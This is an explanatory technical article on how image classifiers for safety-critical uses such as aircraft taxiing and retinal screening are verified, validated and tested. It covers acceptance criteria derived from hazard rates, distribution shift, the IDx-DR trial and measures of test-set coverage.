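# Verification, validation and testing of image classifiers for safety-critical use

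## What is being tested, and what verification, validation and test-and-evaluation mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, usually with a score for each class. Engineers use classifiers, or propose using them, in systems where a wrong class can lead to injury, such as a camera that looks for people and vehicles in front of a taxiing aircraft, a road-sign reader in a car, or software that marks suspected cancer on a scan. Most of these classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from example images rather than rules written by a programmer, so the methods engineers use to approve ordinary software fit them badly. Much of the work on verifying, validating and testing classifiers is a search for evidence that could replace those methods.

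### Training a classifier and measuring its accuracy

Airbus collected video on 400 flights for a project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing that ended in 2020. The classifier in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) takes greyscale pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which the researchers cut from the taxiing video. It assigns each picture to one of four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person, or "negative" for pictures with no object. It would also assign a picture of a deer on the taxiway to one of these classes.

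The network multiplies the pixel values by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple function. It repeats this over many layers, and the last layer outputs one score per class. At first the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are too. To train the network, developers feed in images with known labels. For each batch of images, a training algorithm computes a loss, a number that grows with the mismatch between scores and labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. When the loss stops improving, the developers freeze the weights. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) covers only frozen networks, because a network that keeps learning in flight is no longer the program that was tested.

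The error rate on the training images is a poor guide to the error rate in use, because training adjusts the model to reduce errors on those particular images. A large network can classify nearly every training image correctly by fitting their accidental features, which engineers call overfitting. Developers therefore keep a held-out test set of labelled images that they do not use for training or model selection. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), written at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the US Department of Defense, distinguishes the error rate on the test set (the test error) from the error rate on all the images the model may receive in use (the out-of-sample error). Nobody can compute the out-of-sample error, because nobody has all those images, so developers use the test error to estimate it. For example, 30 mistakes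 on 1,000 test images give an estimate of 3%.

The test error is right on average, as an estimate of the error in use, if the test images and the images in use are drawn independently from the same distribution p(x, y), where p(x, y) is the probability that image x occurs with correct class y. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption and note that developers often make it for systems that will work in an open world. For example, successive video frames of one sign are not independent, and test images from sunny airports do not come from the same distribution as images from winter operations further north. The test score alone does not show when the assumption is false.

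### Verification, validation, test and evaluation, certification

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a system in which a neural network finds and classifies holding-position signs in images from an aircraft's forward-facing camera. A taxiing aircraft must stop at these signs until the controller lets it go on. The system can warn the pilots or brake when the aircraft is about to cross without approval.

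Verification means checking that the classifier meets its stated requirements. Suppose one requirement is to recognise 99% of holding-position signs at distances up to 20 metres. Testers can verify that with enough labelled images. Validation means checking that the requirements, and the system built to them, serve the intended use in its real setting. At 30 knots an aircraft covers 20 metres in about 1.3 seconds, which leaves a pilot too little time to react and stop. The classifier could therefore pass verification while the system failed validation. Footnotes in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) give the usual engineering distinction, that verification concerns whether engineers built the system correctly and validation concerns whether they built the right system.

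Verification and validation are harder to separate for a classifier, because the data define part of the requirement. For example, checking whether the test images resemble the taxiways where the aircraft will operate is part of validation because it concerns the intended use, even though it looks like a technical check on a dataset.

The word "validation" also has an unrelated meaning in machine learning, which causes confusion. Developers commonly withhold 10 to 20% of the training data to compare candidate models and choose among them, and they call this the validation set. Because they choose the model that did well on those images, its score on them overstates its performance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this "tuning data" instead, because US device regulations have their own definition of "validation". In their account of supervised detectors for unfamiliar images,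 Hodge and colleagues use a single "verification set" both to tune the parameters and as the unseen test set. One set cannot serve both purposes because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a test set that anyone uses to optimise the model has become training data.

Medical regulators use "validation" in a third sense. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), uses "external validation" for testing the finished model on separate data, which is closer to verification as defined above. The draft reserves "clinical evaluation" for assessing the whole device together with its users and their workflow. Of the two, only clinical evaluation could reveal that a radiologist ignores correct alerts.

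Test and evaluation (T&E), a term from defence procurement, is the planned measurement of a system's performance to inform a decision on whether to field it. Developmental T&E takes place while the developers can still change the design. Engineers measure the system against its specification, mostly in controlled conditions, and look for faults. In operational T&E, the intended users work with the system in realistic conditions, and evaluators judge whether it does its job. For the sign reader, developmental T&E would include tests on recorded images and runs along chosen taxiways. In operational T&E, ordinary airline crews would use it in the cockpit at a busy airport, at night, with radio traffic and the occasional false warning. Developmental T&E mainly serves verification and operational T&E mainly serves validation, though each provides some evidence for both.

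In certification, an authority examines the evidence and decides whether the system complies with the rules that apply to it. The National Academies list certification and documentation as the last of eight steps in a functional safety assessment, and note that formal certification is mandatory only in some sectors and jurisdictions.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not transfer

Developers of airborne software follow a standard called DO-178C, which grades software by design assurance level (DAL), from E, where a failure has no safety effect, to A, where a failure could be catastrophic. More work is required at the more critical levels. Developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and back, and they measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests execute. For example, if the requirement is to sound a warning when cabin pressure falls below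 a limit, a reviewer can find the comparison in the source code and the test that exercises it. A line that no test executes indicates a missing test or code that no requirement calls for.

A network's source code is a short program of multiplications and additions, and no line of it corresponds to "recognise a stop sign". The network distinguishes one sign from another using its weights, which an algorithm set and which no engineer can read as statements about signs. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a trained model cannot meet the tracing objectives of DO-178C. They also reject treating the weights as a parameter file, like a configuration table, because developers would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents.

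Code coverage fails in the opposite way, because it is too easy to achieve. The program has hardly any branches, so every picture runs through the same lines. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues fed ten randomly picked inputs to each of their networks and executed 100% of the code every time. The same ten inputs activated at most 34% of the networks' internal units, or neurons, and at most 1.5% in the networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Dmitriev and colleagues quote a stronger version of the result from the same work, in which "a single randomly picked test input" was enough for full code coverage. Pei and colleagues proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed lines, but the survey of earlier work in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) reports doubts that high neuron coverage shows a set of tests is effective.

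Dmitriev and colleagues find a route to compliance at Level D, the lowest level with any objectives to meet. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, for which DO-178C has no objectives at Level D. This is a sound reading of the standard, but an engineer learns nothing new from it about what the weights do. Dmitriev and colleagues leave the higher levels to future work.

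The evidence must therefore come largely from data. The National Academies argue that a learned component's training examples take the place of the written functional specification, and that this specification will always be incomplete. The Airbus pictures are 224 by 224 pixels with 256 shades of grey per pixel, so the number of possible images has more than 120,000 digits, far more than any training set could cover. Engineers have to assume some smoothness, so that a picture lying "between" two training pictures gets a suitable answer, but the training procedure does not guarantee this. Formal proof does not yet scale to large networks, so verification, in the National Academies' view, depends on testing.

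The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drew a similar conclusion in a paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021). The agency wanted assurance to focus more on the learning process and on whether the data are correct and representative. It said the main difficulty was guaranteeing adequate performance on unseen operational data. It calls this approach "learning assurance", which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) describes as the agency's counterpart to development assurance for traditional software.

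### The operational design domain

No amount of testing could be enough if "unseen operational data" had no boundary. The operational design domain (ODD) sets that boundary as a written set of conditions under which the classifier has to work, such as weather, light, distance and sensor. Any claim of safety applies only under those conditions.

Developers of self-driving cars usually write the operational design domain (ODD) as scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. For aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes a list of parameters with explicit dimensions, and categories for the data that the system can encounter. EASA's approach has three layers: a concept of operations, an operational domain for the whole system, and an ODD for the learned component alone. According to *Formulating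 a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), developers have had no further guidance on how to write any of the three.

A classifier can fail on images that are inside the ODD. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, but a rare European sign is inside it, even if the training data contain only a handful of images of it. The model may also misclassify a third sign that is well represented in the data, because the developers chose training settings that gave the best overall score but worse results on that sign. Better data collection would help with the rare sign but do little for the third one.

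An ODD also does not specify a distribution. "Daylight, dry, 5 to 60 metres" sets limits, but not how often each combination of conditions occurs within them. The same classifier can therefore have quite different error rates on two valid test sets from the same ODD, one with mostly near signs and one with mostly distant signs.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of images or labels in use and the distribution from which the training and test sets were drawn. The joint probability p(x, y) of an image x and its class y can be written as p(x) times p(y|x) or as p(y) times p(x|y), where p(y|x) is the probability of the class given the image and p(x|y) is the probability of the image given its class. Shifts are usually named according to which of these factors changes.

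In covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes, but the relation between image and label, p(y|x), does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A stop sign is still a stop sign in the dark, so the correct labels do not change. But the model's weights fit the relation between image and label only where training images were plentiful, and the night images fall outside that range. Rain or a blurred lens can cause the same kind of shift.

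In label shift, the proportions of the classes, p(y), change while the distribution of images within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. The National Academies describe medical imaging systems that are trained at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of healthy scans and 20% of diseased ones. Its overall error rate is 2.9% where 5% of patients have the disease and 7.4% where 30% do, even though its weights and its error rate in each class are the same. Real hospitals also differ in scanners and in the severity of disease, so a pure label shift is an idealisation.

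In concept shift, p(y|x) changes but p(x) does not. If eye specialists lower the threshold for referring a patient from a retinal photograph, the correct label for some photographs changes, but a frozen classifier keeps giving the old one. Monitoring the incoming images cannot detect this because their distribution stays the same, so someone has to check newly assigned labels.

Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift as the arrival of a new class, which matches their formula only in the sense that one value of p(y) rises from zero. The practical difference is large because a classifier with fixed classes always has a right answer available under ordinary label shift, but has none for the deer on the taxiway. Such a picture is better treated as an out-of-distribution (OOD) image, one unlike the images from which the training and test sets were drawn.

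### The order in which engineers gather the evidence

IMDRF's draft starts with planning and design, goes on through data collection and model building and tuning to verification and validation, first of the model and then of the device, and after that covers deployment, monitoring and the device's eventual retirement. Brown and colleagues compress the sequence into design, evaluation and deployment, and assign each phase to different people: developers, independent evaluators and operators. Put together with the safety steps that come before any data, the order is roughly this:

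1. Safety engineers write the ODD and derive from the hazards an acceptance criterion, the measured result that the classifier must reach.
2. Developers collect training and tuning data for that ODD, while a separate team specifies and collects the test data.
3. Developers train candidate models, choose one on the tuning data and freeze it.
4. Evaluators measure the frozen model on the held-out test set, and then on degraded and shifted images.
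5. Engineers build the model into the full system and verify that system, and its intended users try it in realistic conditions.
6. Where the sector requires approval, an authority decides on the evidence. Operators then bring the system into service, often in stages, and monitor it.

Step 1 has to come before step 4, because anyone who has seen the score can choose a criterion that it meets. The ODD has to come before the data, because nobody can judge whether a dataset is complete without first stating what it should cover. In practice the steps repeat, because a model that fails in step 4 goes back to the developers, who learn something about the test set from the failure. After a few rounds, they may be fitting the model to the test set without having seen any of its images. Brown and colleagues therefore advise using a new test set for each major evaluation, or having the developers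 hand over the model to evaluators who never release the images.

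## Turning a safety requirement into an acceptance criterion

To set an acceptance criterion, safety engineers work backwards from a harmful outcome. They decide how often they will tolerate it and work out how many of the classifier's errors other safeguards would catch before anyone was harmed. From this they calculate the error rate they can allow the classifier. The calculation is simple, and most of the disagreement is about which safeguards to include and which errors to count.

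### Naming the harm and setting its tolerable rate

Engineers first ask what would happen if each function of the whole system failed. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) do this in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report from a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight-control software. Their example is a camera system that uses a neural network to detect other aircraft. If the system only advises a pilot, they class its failure as Minor when the crew is warned that it has stopped working and Major when the crew is not. The failure without a warning becomes Hazardous if another aircraft is on a collision course at the time. On an autonomous aircraft, that last case is Catastrophic because no pilot is watching for other aircraft.

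The milder ratings for the advisory system depend on an explicit assumption by Cima and colleagues that pilots will watch for traffic as carefully as they did before they had the system. If pilots come to rely on it, the ratings are too low.

Each severity has a tolerable rate. For large aeroplanes, EASA's guidance on system safety (AMC 25.1309) gives the targets below as average probabilities per flight hour. The last column gives the design assurance level that usually goes with each severity.

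| Severity | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | below 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a significant loss of safety margin | below 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | below 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | below 10⁻⁹ | A |

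Engineers then use a fault tree, a diagram of how individual failures combine to cause the accident, to divide the tolerable rate among the parts of the system. Daedalean and EASA removed the fault tree from the public version of their report as confidential, so outsiders cannot check what error rate the network was allowed.

### Giving credit for other barriers

The holding-position sign reader can serve as an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the engineers class an unwarned runway crossing as Major and tolerate 10⁻⁵ such events per flight hour. The aircraft meets two holding-position signs per hour. A second system compares the aircraft's satellite position with an airport map and catches 99% of the signs that the classifier misses. The allowed miss probability per encounter is the tolerable rate divided by the number of encounters per hour and by the share of misses that get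 past the barrier:

10⁻⁵ ÷ (2 × 0.01) = 5 × 10⁻⁴

The classifier may therefore miss one sign in 2,000. Without the barrier, the allowance would be 10⁻⁵ ÷ 2 = 5 × 10⁻⁶, or one sign in 200,000. If the engineers classed a runway crossing as Hazardous because it can end in a collision, the target of 10⁻⁷ would reduce the allowance to the same 5 × 10⁻⁶, even with the barrier.

The calculation is cautious because it treats every uncaught miss as harmful, although the pilots will often see the sign themselves. Engineers can also account for the pilots in the calculation, but they need evidence to support this. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) accept both human oversight and redundant conventional components as reasons to demand less of the learned component. They add that the allocation of safety requirements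 should reflect automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output and stop checking it.

The barrier must also catch 99% of the signs that the classifier misses. Suppose the barrier is a second camera and network, which catches 99% of signs overall but only 90% in fog. If all the classifier's misses happen in fog, harmful events occur at 2 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the target. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA therefore tells applicants to check that redundant items have uncorrelated errors. A satellite receiver is unaffected by fog, so it is a better barrier than a second camera.

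Cima and colleagues doubt that a monitor with a fallback can generally replace assurance of the network itself. Recognising an unsafe situation may be as hard as the original task, and stopping, the obvious fallback, is dangerous on a runway. Even a perfect monitor would only reveal the network's failures, no matter how often they occurred, and would not perform its task. This objection is strong for traffic detection, because the camera may be the only means of detecting an aircraft that does not broadcast its position. It is weaker for the sign reader, because holding positions are fixed and a map can show them.

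The allocation depends partly on cost. The National Academies describe the accuracy target as a trade-off among the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of mitigating errors elsewhere in the design. Developers can plot accuracy against training set size to estimate how many more images a stricter target would require. If that number is unrealistic, a second barrier may be cheaper.

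### Counting errors per class and per encounter

The allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁴ applies only to the classifier's failure to report a holding-position sign that the aircraft meets. Overall accuracy combines this error with all the others. Suppose a test covers 10,000 encounters, 100 of which involve holding-position signs. Classifier A misses 50 of these signs and makes no other mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.5%. Classifier B misses one and raises 149 false alarms, so its accuracy is 98.5%. A has the higher accuracy even though it misses fifty times as many holding-position signs.

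Some errors on the same sign can also be more harmful than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less serious than reading it as 70 mph. A full criterion therefore limits each kind of confusion separately. If the system encounters nᵢ objects of class i per hour, reports class j for a share P(j|i) of them, and that mistake leads to harm with probability hᵢⱼ, then the expected rate of harm is the sum of nᵢ × P(j|i) × hᵢⱼ over all pairs with i ≠ j. This sum must stay below the tolerable rate.

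Loose wording can make an acceptance criterion ineffective. One example requirement in AMLAS is to identify the presence of any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". If accuracy here means the share of all answers that are correct, a detector that never reports anyone would pass when fewer than 7% of the images contain a person. The requirement should set a minimum share of people to be detected and a separate limit on false alarms.

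A classifier can meet the limit for a whole class and still perform poorly in some conditions. If 4% of sign encounters happen in fog, a classifier could miss 1% of the signs there and add only 4 × 10⁻⁴ to its overall miss rate, which is within the allowance. Crews at a foggy airport would then face a much higher risk than average. For this reason, Cima and colleagues want developers to check average errors on subsets of the operating conditions. The National Academies go further and call for verified accuracy throughout the operating domain, with lower error rates in the scenarios where mistakes do more harm.

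Testers have to count missed signs rather than missed frames, because a camera takes many frames of each sign and the errors in them are not always independent. At ten frames per second, a five-second approach yields 50 frames. If the network missed the sign in each frame independently with probability 10%, it would miss it in all 50 with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Cima and colleagues explain why multiplying frame error rates in this way gives a far too optimistic answer. Some errors are isolated, and a change of one pixel in the next frame may be enough to correct them. Others come from conditions with little training data, and these tend to continue from frame to frame. For example, a dirty sign in low sun may be unreadable for the whole approach.

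A per-frame rate can make false alarms seem rarer than they are. At ten frames per second, a false alarm on 0.1% of frames means 36 false alarms per hour. Tracking software, which links detections across frames, can suppress isolated false alarms. EASA's worked procedure includes a step for calculating how such post-processing changes the failure probabilities.

### The dispute over error rates in the safety assessment

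The sign calculation treats the classifier's miss probability like a hardware failure rate, but conventional airborne software has no such rate. A relay wears out, so its maker can estimate failures per hour from experience. Software instead fails whenever an input reaches a design error, and engineers have no accepted way to predict how often that will happen. Developing software to a given DO-178C level therefore does not give it a failure rate. Safety engineers assign the software an assurance level and put no probability for it in the fault tree.

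Where the safety assessment needs numbers, EASA's concept paper calls for test metrics that give a conservative estimate of the probability of each of the classifier's failure modes. Applicants first list the ways the classifier can fail and choose a metric for each. They then add a margin for the generalisation gap, the difference between the error measured in development and the error on unseen data. If the margin is too large for the system to meet its target, they can constrain the training to get a tighter bound on the gap or change the system's architecture. In a footnote, EASA concedes that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation.

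Supporters of including a classifier's error rate in a fault tree can argue that engineers have long combined sensors whose errors they know only statistically. Cima and colleagues treat the network as one more noisy sensor. A classifier that misses one sign in 2,000 is working as built, and leaving that rate out of the fault tree would amount to assuming that the classifier never misses.

The main counterargument is that a frozen network gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so its miss rate depends on which pictures it receives. An airline whose aircraft pass the same unreadable sign every morning gets a failure every morning, however low the average miss rate across all airports. EASA acknowledges that the estimated errors are averages and tells applicants to take this into account, but does not explain how. Showing a miss rate as low as 5 × 10⁻⁶ also takes far more encounters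 than most test sets contain.

The sensor argument justifies including the number, but not relying on it alone. EASA asks for both an assurance level and measured performance. It also limits how critical the classifier may be, and will initially accept no learned component that contains items at level A or B. Under the usual mapping, the sign reader's Major failure corresponds to level C, the highest level EASA will initially accept.

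The limit remains part of EASA's approach. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying its proposed rules begin by "limiting the criticality level of AI systems". EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August 2026. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA asks that AI assurance evidence have "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment".

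### Human performance, existing devices and the cost of errors

Many fields have no table of tolerable rates. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking risk acceptance criteria from an existing system, standards, or the judgement of experts and users. For cancer screening, they expect the required true-positive and false-positive rates to reflect what human experts achieve and how closely a clinician checks the output.

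Human performance is an attractive benchmark because the public already accepts it, but it is hard to define. Radiologists differ from one another, and two readers together perform differently from one. The measured gap between human and machine performance also depends on how the correct answers were determined. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which one model's errors fell by a relative 30% after the researchers changed only the labels. The first labels came from a majority vote of three retinal specialists, and the second from the same specialists discussing their disagreements. A criterion such as "95% sensitivity" therefore means little without a description of how the labels were made.

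Replacing a person with a learned component can also force engineers to quantify something for the first time. Society lets a qualified driver decide in the moment what is safe enough, but for a learned component, designers and domain experts have to agree on a threshold in advance.

Comparison with an existing device is simpler, because evaluators can run both on the same cases. The existing device is a fair benchmark only if the new one does the same job in the same setting. If a specialist always checked the existing device's output, matching its performance does not show that the classifier is safe to use without one. The comparison can also lead evaluators to accept the older device's weaknesses in the new one.

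A third approach is to assign a loss to each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a sign is present, L_M the loss from a miss and L_F the loss from a false alarm. Not warning has an expected loss of p × L_M, and warning has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_F. Warning has the lower expected loss when p is above L_F ÷ (L_F + L_M). If the loss from a miss is 99 times the loss from a false alarm, the system should warn whenever the probability exceeds 1%.

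False alarms can also have serious consequences. In the advisory traffic system, Cima and colleagues class spurious alerts during take-off and landing as Major because they add to the crew's workload at a critical time. On an autonomous aircraft, they class misleading traffic detection as Catastrophic because it could make the aircraft pitch down close to the ground.

### Choosing the decision threshold

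A classifier normally reports the class with the highest score, regardless of how serious each kind of error would be. In an example from Cima and colleagues, a network gives a picture scores of 0.8 for background, 0.1 for rotorcraft and 0.1 for fixed-wing aircraft, so it reports background. If the scores are read as probabilities, there is a 20% chance that an aircraft is present, and few pilots would want the system to give no alert. Developers can instead set a decision threshold and have the system report an aircraft whenever the aircraft score exceeds the threshold.

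The cost formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that cases with a score of 0.7 are correct about 70% of the time. Cima and colleagues note that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, although developers can rescale the scores after training. With uncalibrated scores, developers can still choose a threshold by counting misses and false alarms at each candidate value.

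Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose the sign reader's scores for holding-position signs and for other signs follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres six standard deviations apart, which is better separation than many classifiers achieve. A threshold that keeps misses to 5 × 10⁻⁴ then gives a false alarm on 0.3% of other signs. If the aircraft passes 40 other signs per hour, the crew gets one false warning about every seven hours. Without the satellite barrier, the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ requires a lower threshold, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 6%, or more than two false warnings per hour, so pilots would soon start to ignore them.

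With the centres only four standard deviations apart, even the looser limit gives false alarms on 24% of other signs. No threshold can fix this, so the developers need a better classifier, a better camera or another barrier. Real scores rarely follow bell curves that far into the tails, so developers have to measure the trade-off. They should do this on the tuning data and freeze the threshold with the model.

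### A criterion fixed in advance: the IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI diagnostic device that the FDA authorised, had to meet criteria of this kind. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary-care office get a recommendation on whether to refer the patient, without an eye specialist looking at the pictures first. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) report its main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*.

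The study enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary-care sites in the United States. Staff at the sites took the pictures after a short standard training. A separate reading centre in Wisconsin determined the correct answers by grading wider photographs and three-dimensional scans of the same patients, taken by certified photographers. Each patient was one case and counted as diseased if either eye had more than mild retinopathy or diabetic swelling of the central retina.

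The preset thresholds were 85% for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the device detects, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Separate thresholds were essential because 198 of the 819 patients in the main analysis had the disease, so a device that called everyone healthy would have been 76% accurate.

The observed sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%), and the observed specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both exceeded their thresholds, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The evidence is stronger for specificity because its whole interval lies above the threshold. The interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the true sensitivity could still be 82% or 83%. The device missed about 25 of the 198 diseased patients.

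The device could grade the images of 96.1% of patients (interval 94.6% to 97.3%). This figure belongs beside sensitivity and specificity, because a classifier can improve its apparent sensitivity by rejecting difficult images. Patients whose images the device could not grade did not count towards either measure, and they still needed an examination elsewhere.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 and created a device class for software of this type. Later applicants in that class must report a confidence interval for each performance measure and test how results vary with the user and the camera. They must also justify any analysis that treats several images of one patient as independent.

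Later trials have been more detailed. *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection of Referrable and Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ipp et al., 2021) tested a competing system, EyeArt, and reported results for sight-threatening disease separately. For more-than-mild disease, EyeArt's sensitivity was 95.5% and its specificity 85.0%. Its sensitivity was higher than IDx-DR's and its specificity lower, although the two trials had different patients.

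*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) reports a trial of whether such a device helps patients get screened. The researchers randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI examination during a clinic visit or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the referral group.

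## Building a test set and measuring what it covers

An acceptance criterion limits the classifier's errors across the whole operational design domain (ODD), but evaluators can only count errors on the images in the test set. Engineers therefore have to check how well the test set covers the ODD before they can trust the classifier's score.

### From the ODD to data requirements

Engineers list the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD), such as weather and distance, and divide each into ranges. They tag every image with its range on each parameter, then count the images in each combination of ranges, or cell. An empty cell is a set of conditions in which nobody has tested the classifier. The second issue of EASA's concept paper describes this count as one way to check a data set.

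The width of the ranges is a matter of judgement. A single range called "fog" groups light mist with 50-metre visibility, but halving every range multiplies the number of cells by 64 if there are six parameters.

EASA also wants parameters for the sensor, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. It expects specialists in the aircraft system and in machine learning to review the list of parameters. Applicants must set other requirements for the data, including a record of where each image came from, rules for labelling, and how separate the training and test sets must be.

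*Runway Sign Classifier* gives the data requirements for its holding-position sign reader and a traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to the images carrying its tag.

| Parameter | Required values | Images in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | San Francisco, Boston, San Diego | Boston 218, San Diego 48, no row for San Francisco |
| Weather | Fair, rain, snow, fog | 228, 108, 48, 96 |
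| Time of day | Dawn, morning, afternoon, dusk | 180, 156, 72, 144 |
| Distance to sign | 10–12, 12–14, 14–16 m | 552 under a single tag |
| Camera height | 1.0–1.3, 1.3–1.6, 1.6–1.9 m | 552 under a single tag |
| Lateral offset | 0–0.7, 0.7–1.4, 1.4–2 m | No row |

The requirements define 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 cells. The matrix lists 552 images, so at least 744 cells (57%) are empty, even if no two images share a cell. The matrix has 48 images for the 324 cells with snow.

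The true number of empty cells is probably higher, but the matrix is too coarse to show it. Distance and height have one tag each instead of three. The weather tags add up to 480, so at least 72 images have no weather tag. The developers also made a separate set of simulated images for each of the system's two networks, and the paper does not identify which set the matrix describes.

Read literally, the requirements only demand that each value appear somewhere in the data, so four well-chosen images could meet them without covering all 1,296 cells. Some cells are also unrealistic, such as the 108 that combine San Diego with snow. A more serious gap is that the list of times omits night, when large airports still operate. One of the two networks reached an average precision of 100% on its test images, but without counts per cell nobody can tell how much of the ODD those images cover.

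### Completeness and representativeness

A test set is complete if it contains every relevant condition, and representative if it contains them in the proportions that occur in use. EASA requires both, but they conflict when a condition is rare. If fog accounts for 3% of sign encounters, a representative set of 500 images has about 15 in fog, too few to measure a low miss rate in those conditions. Adding fog images makes the fog result more precise but distorts the overall average.

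Evaluators can correct the average by weighting each condition by how often it occurs in use. If w_c is the share of encounters that occur in condition c, and e_c is the error rate measured in that condition, the overall error rate in use is the sum of w_c × e_c. Suppose the sign reader misses 1% of signs in fair weather, 2% in rain, 5% in snow and 10% in fog. With the weather mix in the matrix, where a fifth of the tagged images show fog, the average is 3.4%. With an assumed operational mix of 85% fair weather, 10% rain, 2% snow and 3% fog, it is 1.45%. The correction works only if the images in each condition are typical of that condition and someone has measured how often each condition occurs.

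To check completeness, EASA suggests counting the images in each cell and using principal component analysis, which compresses each image to two or three numbers for plotting. Empty areas in the plot may indicate missing kinds of image, and dense clusters may indicate too many similar ones. To check representativeness, it suggests standard statistical tests on quantities such as time of day or image brightness. A chi-square test, for example, compares the number of images in each weather category with the number expected from the mix of weather in operation. EASA wants applicants to set the requirements for choosing a technique in advance, so that they cannot pick whichever test their data pass.

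A data set with extra fog images will fail the chi-square test because it deliberately overrepresents fog. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping a random sample of real encounters to estimate average performance and a separate set to test rare conditions.

EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to try out such checks. Its final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), describes trials on several kinds of data, including photographs of dents and lightning damage on aircraft. The ODD for the photographs covered indoor and outdoor images, but the images were not tagged as either, so nobody could count them separately. The training set had 3,659 images of dents but only 28 of lightning damage.

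Most of the tools in the trials measured data quality in general, and none measured completeness or representativeness separately. The MLEAP Consortium concluded that the field is at "a low degree of maturity" and that developers should combine several methods, some before training and some after. Comparing two data sets was easier than comparing one with the real world. However, a test set can closely resemble the training set even when both lack images of real-world conditions such as snow.

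Any absolute check needs reliable information on how often each condition occurs in operation, which developers often do not have. As a first step, the consortium proposes that developers document how they assessed their data and why they chose those methods, so that experts can judge whether the assessment is sufficient. Even this modest requirement would have made clear which images the sign reader's matrix describes.

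### Combinatorial coverage

Filling every cell soon becomes impossible, since ten parameters with four ranges each give more than a million cells. Combinatorial, or t-way, coverage is a weaker target taken from ordinary software testing. For t = 2, every pair of values from two different parameters must appear together in at least one image, such as fog with dusk or snow with the longest distance. For t = 3, the same applies to every triple of values from three different parameters.

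The sign reader's six parameters give 166 pairs of values. Each image contains 15 of these pairs, and 25 well-chosen images can cover all 166. The parameters give 732 triples, which 64 well-chosen images can cover. Testers can also measure an existing data set's coverage by calculating the share of pairs or triples it contains.

The test set is smaller because it need not cover larger combinations. Suppose the classifier fails only when rain, dusk, the longest distance and the widest lateral offset occur together. Weather, time, distance and offset have 144 combinations, so 64 images leave at least 80 untested, possibly including this one, even if they cover every triple. That risk is reasonable in ordinary software, where most failures need only a few conditions at once. A network combines all the pixels of an image to produce its scores, so engineers have less reason to expect its failures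 to depend on so few conditions.

Evaluators also learn almost nothing about the error rate for a pair of conditions from a single image. A classifier that misses 20% of signs in fog at dusk will usually pass a test with one such image. Combinatorial coverage helps find gaps in a test set, but evaluators still need many images in the conditions that matter most.

### What a list of parameters leaves out

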